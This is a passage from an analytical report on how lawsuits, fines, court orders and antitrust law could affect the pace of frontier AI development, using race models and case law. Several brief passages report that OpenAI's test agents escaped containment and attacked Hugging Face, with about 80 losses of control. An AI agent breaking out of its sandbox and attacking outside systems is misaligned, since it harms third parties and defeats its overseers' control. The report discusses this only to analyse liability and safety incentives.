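Anthropic is convenient for comparison because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.96 billion from July through September, or about $184 million a day. Revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). For OpenAI, a useful comparison is the $122 billion it raised from investors in March 2026 (Your AI Reference, 2026).

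| Sum | Compared with | Ratio | Could it alter a training budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement: $1.5 billion | Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | 9%, or eight days' revenue | Hardly, in 2026 |
| *Musk v. Altman* claim: up to about $109 billion from OpenAI | OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026 | 90% | Yes, if OpenAI had to pay in cash |
| Maximum EU AI Act fine on Anthropic in 2026: about $138 million | Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | 0.8%, or 18 hours' revenue | No |
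| Maximum fine under California's SB 53: $1 million per violation | The same | 0.006%, or 8 minutes' revenue | Only with thousands of violations |
| Maximum fine under New York's RAISE Act: $3 million for a repeat violation | The same | 0.02%, or 23 minutes' revenue | Only with thousands of violations |

The Bartz settlement was a much bigger burden when Anthropic agreed to it in 2025, because it equaled about a third of the company's revenue that year. Anthropic could pay in four installments, two of $300 million and two of $450 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the deadline for the last installment as September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that comes first. November's share sale may therefore have made it due earlier.

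If Anthropic had instead taken the whole $1.5 billion out of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, it would have cut that spending by 17%, from the $8.945 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, better methods would make up for that cut in about five weeks. Anthropic did not need to make this cut, because it had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

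In January 2026 Musk's expert in *Musk v. Altman* put the defendants' wrongful gains at up to $134 billion, of which about $25 billion was Microsoft's. Musk lost in May, so neither OpenAI nor Microsoft owes him anything. Even if he had won the full amount, the effect on research would have depended on the form of payment. OpenAI's gains were mostly an increase in the value of its shares, and a judge could have ordered it to hand over shares instead of cash. That would have reduced the existing owners' stakes without reducing the number of chips the company had.

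The EU's 3% limit applies to turnover in the previous financial year, which favors very fast-growing companies. For Anthropic, the maximum fine in 2027 could be about ten times as large as in 2026, or roughly $1.5 billion if its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the quarter before. The limit is harsher on companies that earn most of their money outside AI. Google's parent took in about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine could be around $12 billion.

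Penalties under older state laws depend mainly on how a judge counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, California could seek about $200,000 from OpenAI if each of the roughly 80 losses of control counted as one violation, or $44 million if each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face logged did. The count can be much higher when a case concerns what a company told the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 communications.

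### Predictable costs and open-ended liability

A company can budget for a penalty with a known maximum, but not for open-ended liability, where the number of claims and the amount of each are uncertain. Insurers, lenders and investors then have to allow for the worst case, and the developer may pay higher premiums or interest years before any judgment.

US copyright law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringed. The Bartz case covered about 482,000 works, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion, the latter nearly sixteen times its revenue that year. Anthropic settled for about $3,100 a work, which removed that uncertainty before its largest fundraising. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that the judge overruled all 53 objections when she gave final approval. Several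 people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

Anthropic described its remaining risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. The statement is dated October 26, and the company amended it on November 2. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the statement's section on risks has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The particular warnings are more informative than the section's length, which is weak evidence of danger because a long list of warnings also protects a company against shareholders who later complain that it hid something.

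- **Insurance.** Anthropic says that its policies may not give "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" an AI incident could cause, and that no single insurer may have the capacity, as Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports. Its insurance did not fully pay for the Bartz settlement either.
- **Promises to others.** The company has given some indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, that have no upper limit. Insurance for its directors and officers is also becoming more expensive, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.
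- **Copyright.** Anthropic defends its training as fair use but tells investors that the question is new and that it could still be liable (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*).
- **Fixed commitments.** By the November amendment, Anthropic had committed itself to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

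Access to capital matters more than any single payment. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and attributed much of it to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost more than three times as much as the Bartz settlement. A developer in this position could easily pay a large fine, but it would be in trouble if investors stopped trusting it, because it would still owe the money for the chips.

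Investors still bought Anthropic's shares after it had disclosed these legal risks and four nonprofits had asked a court to freeze its development of more capable models. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in November, and its shares rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers may have demanded a lower price because of the risk, but nobody has published an estimate of the discount.

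A judgment can have a much greater effect than a warning. A defendant that loses in a US federal court must normally post a bond to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal, and few insurers would guarantee tens of billions of dollars. The oil company Texaco had a similar problem in 1985, when a Texas jury awarded its rival Pennzoil $10.5 billion and state law appeared to require a bond for the whole amount. Some suppliers began to demand payment in advance, and in 1987 Texaco filed for bankruptcy, although it was profitable. It then settled for $3 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (1988) compared the two companies' share prices and found that for each dollar Texaco's shareholders lost, Pennzoil's gained only about 17 cents, so much of the damage came from the dispute itself rather than the transfer of money.

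Liability has less influence on a company when it exceeds what the company can pay. If an AI accident caused $1 trillion in harm and the developer had $131 billion, the victims could collect at most about 13% of their losses, and the developer's owners would have no financial reason to worry about the rest. Insurance would reduce this problem, since an insurer would inspect the developer before agreeing to cover it, but only if insurers were willing to sell enough coverage. In the 1950s, private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because they could not get enough insurance. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised public money for losses above what private insurers would cover, and the industry went ahead.

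### The burden of the case itself

A lawsuit burdens an AI developer even if the developer wins. A well-documented example is the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the publishers might need them as evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days, but now had to store them separately, including temporary chats. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, and the duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26.

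The publishers then asked to examine 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the judge later ordered it to produce. OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to retrieve and de-identify the smaller sample and 36 weeks for the larger one. The work required engineers as well as lawyers, but OpenAI has not published how many people it assigned or what they would have done instead. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, while the preservation order was in force.

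Legal fees are small by the standards of the industry. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. OpenAI's bill is not public, but even if it were ten times as high, it would be less than a thousandth of what the company raised in March 2026. In the Bartz case, the authors' lawyers take their fees out of the $1.5 billion settlement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted only part of the fees they requested (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026), which leaves more for the authors but does not change what Anthropic pays.

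Litigation also takes up executives' time, which is harder to replace than money. Altman had to testify and face cross-examination during the three-week trial in *Musk v. Altman*. He and Brockman had also given evidence and consulted lawyers before the trial. No public record shows how many working days this took, or that it delayed a model.

There is also little evidence that litigation has delayed transactions. OpenAI completed its restructuring before SoftBank's deadline even though Musk's suit was pending, and Anthropic completed its share sale within weeks of filing for it. A pending case may still have made either deal more expensive, since lawyers had to describe the case and investors had to assess it.

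### Studies of liability and innovation

No study has measured how liability affects frontier AI developers, but economists studying other industries have found that it can either slow or speed up development.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large US manufacturers in the early 1980s. They measured each company's exposure by the cost of its product liability insurance and related it to research spending as a share of sales. Low or moderate liability costs were associated with more research, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending by about 15%. The increase was mainly in research on products rather than manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But companies with risky products may do more research for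 other reasons, and the study's statistical controls can't completely rule that out.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines a case closer to an experiment. In 1990 Vitek, a small company whose jaw implants had failed in many patients, went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont won most of the cases, but each implant had contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon, so defending the lawsuits cost far more than the sales had brought in. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

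Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own polymer patents did not fall significantly, so the lawsuits did the most damage to the companies that depended on DuPont. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most such claims.

Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), which examined US states that had limited damages for medical malpractice. Patents on medical devices fell by about 15% in those states after the limits took effect, and fell most in fields where patients sue doctors most often. This is probably because doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for safer equipment, and a limit on damages makes that equipment less valuable to them. Their *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) also found that inventors produced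 more ways to reduce radiation from medical scanners after publicity about patients who had received overdoses in 2009.

These results are consistent with each other. DuPont could not redesign the jaw implant and earned almost nothing from it, so its cheapest response was to leave the market. A manufacturer that controls a product's design and depends on it for income has a reason to make it safer instead. Liability is therefore most likely to redirect research when the company that pays can reduce the danger at a reasonable cost, and most likely to reduce research when the company can't.

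OpenAI is in the manufacturer's position with escaped agents. It runs the tests, can isolate them better, and has no other business to switch to. Damages for each break-in would give it a reason to spend more on containment and monitoring, which might take some staff and chips away from making models more capable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that Anthropic has told investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position.

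A company that rents out chips has much less control over what an AI developer does with them. If courts made such companies liable for their customers' accidents, some might behave as DuPont did and refuse to supply AI developers. That would slow research far more than any fine now available under EU or state AI law. Unlike DuPont, though, chip owners would be refusing some of their biggest customers, so they would probably first demand higher prices, proof of insurance, and the right to inspect how those customers run dangerous tests.

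## What happens to rivals when one developer is restrained

A court order binds the defendants and anyone who acts together with them. Other developers can keep building models, so a remedy that delays one company by a year may delay the field by much less. Frontier delay is how much later any developer first reaches a given capability because of a remedy. It depends on how long the order lasts, how far ahead the defendant was, and what its rivals do in the meantime.

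### A simple model

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its closest rival when a court stops it for d months. If the rival keeps working at its usual speed, then:

frontier delay = the smaller of L and d

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival when a court orders it to stop work for nine months. The rival takes three months to reach the point where the leader stopped, then leads for the remaining six. New capabilities arrive three months later than they would have without the order, and the former leader resumes work six months behind.

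Extending that order to two years would not delay the frontier further, but the former leader would resume 21 months behind instead of six. If the defendant was not the leader when the order began, L is zero and the order does not delay the frontier.

Leads among US developers seem to be short. In Ho and colleagues' index, the ten best models were within a few months of each other. In March 2026 a White House economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, counted at least five frontier labs and said one overtook another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Both comparisons are of public models, so a developer with a strong unreleased model could have a longer research lead than outsiders can see.

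### When rivals speed up or slow down

Rivals could speed up by hiring the defendant's researchers, winning its customers, attracting its investors or renting chips it no longer needs. They could also slow down. Some may have been copying the defendant and would have nothing new to copy. Others may feel less pressure to compete, or fear that the same plaintiff will sue them next.

If rivals work at s times their usual speed during the order, and the order is long enough for them to catch up, the frontier delay becomes L − (s − 1)d. For a three-month lead and a nine-month order:

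| Rivals' speed during the order | When they catch up | Frontier delay | Former leader resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% slower | After 4 months | 5.25 months | 3.75 months behind |
| Unchanged | After 3 months | 3 months | 6 months behind |
| 25% faster | After 2.4 months | 0.75 months | 8.25 months behind |

If rivals sped up by one-third, they would cancel the delay. If the order lasted two years, they would only need to speed up by one-eighth, so a long order against one company can easily cause no delay.

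In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much rivals might slow down by choice. Each developer in the model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI systems more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of every developer.

In the main example, three developers each spend half their computing power on this research. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a rule made all three choose the pace that is best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

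If only one developer adopted the slower pace, the other two would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, because each would be more likely to win the prize and so would have more to lose from a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the two would finish in about 20 months instead of 18, delaying the frontier by only two months.

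Most of that reduction in risk comes from the restrained developer nearly stopping its dangerous research. A remedy against one company can therefore be worthwhile even if it barely delays frontier AI development, provided that the company was responsible for a large part of the danger.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the number of developers from another group's scenario. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model leaves out movements of staff, customers and chips, which are the main reasons to expect rivals to speed up.

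Gan also finds that developers would slow to the jointly best pace if all of them published every advance immediately, because none could get ahead. Musk's request for open research would not have had this effect, since it applied to OpenAI alone and its rivals could have kept their own secrets.

### How rivalry affects caution

Rivals may also become more or less careful when a court removes a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of this. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds advanced AI first. It succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

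Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then in equilibrium:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

When enmity between teams (e) and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (μ) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams, 75% with four and 50% with two. Halving enmity lowers the five-team chance to 60%. Raising μ also lowers the chance of disaster, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

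The result changes if the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a court removes the leader, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the chance rises to 90%. But if the capabilities were 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, removing the leader would lower the chance from 95% to 55%.

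In this model, restraining a leader that is far ahead is dangerous if the teams behind it are close together. Restraining one of two front-runners makes the other more cautious. Today's developers are close enough together that restraining one would probably leave several others racing, so the effect on caution would be small.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about each other's capabilities usually makes teams less careful, which is a reason to keep capability results confidential when a court orders disclosure. Their model has important limits, because it assumes that teams choose their precautions only once and that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing a prototype, long before any developer had won the race.

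In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. People playing a game risk much less than executives do. Still, a developer that resumes six months behind its rivals will be tempted to cut corners on safety, so a court should keep its safety conditions in force after lifting a halt.

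### One defendant, five defendants and China

The model gives very different results for the pending lawsuits. The table assumes that rivals' speed does not change, that OpenAI leads by one month, and that the best Chinese developer is seven months behind the US frontier.

| Developers under the order | Frontier delay from a six-month halt | Frontier delay from a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 1 month | 1 month |
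| Five leading US developers | 6 months | 7 months |
| Every developer in the world | 6 months | 24 months |

OpenAI's one-month lead is an assumption. The seven-month figure is Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of how far the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones on average since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

Florida's request would therefore do little to slow frontier development, even if it stopped OpenAI's research completely. The four nonprofits' suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX could slow it much more, because it covers the developers most likely to overtake each other. But Microsoft is not a defendant, and it, rather than a Chinese company, might be the best developer outside that order. It has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, so it could continue from nearly the same point unless the judge treated it as acting together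 with OpenAI. Researchers could also leave the five companies to start new ones.

A California judge could probably stop a Chinese company from selling a model in the state, but could not realistically stop it from training one in Hangzhou. If the five US companies could not release anything new, some of their customers would switch to Chinese models, giving Chinese developers more revenue and feedback.

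Limited computing power is the main obstacle for Chinese developers. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, the United States had about 75% of the capacity of large AI computing clusters and China had 15%, although the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total. US export controls also restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If US developers released nothing new, Chinese ones would soon run out of better models to imitate. If this halved their speed, they would need 14 months to reach the level where the US companies had stopped, and a two-year freeze would delay the frontier by 19 months instead of seven.

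### Does restraint help less careful developers?

Opponents of restraining a developer argue that doing so passes the lead to someone worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such programs have far fewer resources than a frontier developer, so their number matters less than how careful the closest few rivals are.

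A developer that reports its accidents is easier to sue than one that doesn't look for them, so lawsuits could stop the wrong company. If that developer is also more careful than its closest rival, stopping it could make the next advance more dangerous, because the rival might make it instead.

Supporters of restraint reply that being in the lead is not evidence of being careful. The company under threat of an order in Florida and California is the one whose agents attacked Hugging Face, so a court may well be restraining the less careful developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing itself makes the leader less safe, because it leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws human and AI labor towards making models more capable. A country that wins by racing may therefore lose much of the safety it hoped to gain by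 staying ahead.

The argument about China depends largely on how long the order lasts. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, a six-month halt covering all the leading US developers would still leave them about a month ahead. A halt of OpenAI alone would give the lead to another American company. The argument is serious against the nonprofits' proposal, which has no reported end date, but weak against a short order that ends when a developer can contain its agents. A judge can also order a review after a few months to check whether developers not covered by the order are catching up.

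The objection is also weak against orders that make research safer without stopping it. A developer might lose a few weeks isolating its hacking tests properly, but it could easily have lost that time to another break-in.

### Rivals as plaintiffs

A company with a competing model has a reason to want an order that outlasts the defendant's lead. Musk owned xAI when he asked a court to restructure OpenAI and remove its leaders. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) noted that a victory could set back a major rival and let xAI leap ahead. OpenAI said Musk was motivated partly by "a desire to derail a competing AI company".

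A claim brought from that motive can still be true. A rival often understands the technology better than a regulator does, and can pay for a long case. But a rival gains from any remedy that hurts the defendant, even one that does nothing to repair the wrong. US antitrust law deals with this by requiring a competitor that sues to show that its harm came from a loss of competition. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected damages for bowling alleys that had sued over profits they lost because a competitor stayed in business.

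xAI also sued OpenAI in its own name, in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had taken trade secrets when it hired xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. The second concentrated on a presentation that a senior xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted secrets about its Grok 4 model because it was behind in reinforcement learning.

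On June 15 Lin dismissed the case again, this time permanently. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. She wrote that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they did it. OpenAI said Li never worked for the company.

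The decision protects a common way for knowledge to spread between developers. If a court order led OpenAI's researchers to leave, rivals could interview them about their work without much legal risk, as long as they did not seek confidential details.

A trade-secret suit with better evidence can affect research quickly. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, accused Uber of using files that an engineer had taken. Within three months a judge ordered Uber to keep the engineer away from work on lidar, a type of laser sensor. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. The judge did not stop Uber's whole driverless-car program, though that would have benefited Waymo.

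### The Google search judgment

Some remedies are meant to help rivals. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely by paying Apple and other companies to make Google the default. The Justice Department and a group of states asked him to order Google to sell its Chrome browser and possibly, at a later date, its Android phone operating system. He refused both requests in September 2025.

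Mehta found that the plaintiffs had overreached, because Google had imposed the illegal restraints through its contracts, not through Chrome or Android. A break-up requires clearer evidence that the violation produced the defendant's market power than a ban on bad conduct does, and he did not find that evidence. He also expected a sale of Chrome to be messy and risky, since the browser depends on Google's staff and computers.

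Generative AI was the other major influence on the decision. When the government sued in 2020, ChatGPT did not exist. By 2025 Mehta thought that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any conventional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. According to the journalist Adi Robertson, he seemed to doubt at a remedies hearing that a conventional search engine would ever rival Google. Google's lawyer argued that ChatGPT's sudden success showed how quickly the market could change without long restrictions.

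The judge did, however, bar Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, so it cannot protect its AI products with the kind of contract it had used for search. The final judgment followed on December 5, 2025, after the two sides had argued over what his opinion meant (Badini, 2025, *Antitrust remedies in United States v. Google*). Its restrictions last six years, and most were due to take effect by mid-2026, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

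Google must share several things with competitors that meet security and privacy standards:

- **Index data.** Competitors can get a one-time copy of basic information about the web pages in Google's search index, such as their addresses and when Google last visited them.
- **User data.** Google must also share some records of what people searched for and clicked on, which help a search engine rank its results.
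- **Search results.** For up to five years, competitors can buy results from Google while they build their own services.

Google can keep its ranking algorithms and advertising data. AI companies can qualify as competitors, and The American Bazaar cites a Reuters report that OpenAI could be among those to benefit. The head of ChatGPT had testified that access to Google's data would help OpenAI build a better product faster. The data would mostly improve chatbots' answers about current facts, so it would probably affect the pace of deployment more than the pace of research.

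Google appealed in January 2026, and the government and states filed their own appeal on February 3 (Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026)). In its opening brief, filed in May, Google asked the appeals court to throw out both the finding of liability and the remedies (PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*). In July the government asked the court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies (MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026)).

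One dispute is over Google's payments to be the default. Mehta still allows them as long as the deal is not exclusive, partly because he feared that a ban would hurt the companies that receive them. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google amicus brief* describes the objection of eight economists, lawyers and technologists, who say these payments helped entrench the monopoly. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the government filed the final version of its brief on October 21 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal*, 2026, cover).

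Unlike an antitrust judge, someone suing to slow AI down does not want rivals to catch up. The strong competition that led Judge Mehta not to make Google sell Chrome would also weaken the effect of any order that restrained OpenAI alone.

### Can developers agree to slow down?

An order covering every leading developer would avoid much of this problem, as would an agreement among them. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that over nine hours that day, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace.

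Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company choosing on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

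The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applied this law to four ways of pausing AI development.

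| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Developers contract to pause when any of their models fails a danger test | High | They have agreed to restrict output, which judges usually condemn automatically |
| Each developer promises a shared auditor to pause when anyone's model fails | Considerable | One company's failure still stops another's work, but independent tests give them a better defense |
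| A law requires the pause | None | They are obeying the law |

A court order that bound all five US developers would be closest to a legal requirement. A joint settlement would be riskier, because the companies would be negotiating limits on competition among themselves, and a judge's approval might not protect them from lawsuits by other plaintiffs.

A safety motive is a poor defense for restraining competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that racing makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that they were setting a technical safety standard,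 which judges usually assess under the rule of reason.

The subscribers still have to prove an agreement existed. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Executives who praise the same proposal on the same day have not necessarily promised each other anything, and US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for regulation. A written limit on training, with a way to verify compliance, would be much better evidence. But an effective agreement would need those same terms, because Gan's model predicts that developers would break a voluntary pledge to get ahead.

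Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the request (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

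Their suspicion is understandable, since an agreement not to compete can protect leading companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both positions are compatible with refusing an exemption for a general slowdown. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating in November whether such an exemption was necessary.

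The White House accord of September 29 does not commit AI developers to slow down when a rival is restrained. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but not to limit how fast they develop models. This makes the accord easier to defend under antitrust law but much less useful for slowing development.

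Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. They can also register a joint research or standards project under a federal law that requires courts to judge the project under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and registration would not cover an agreement only to develop AI more slowly. If subscribers proved that such an agreement was illegal and had cost them money, the developers would owe them three times their losses.
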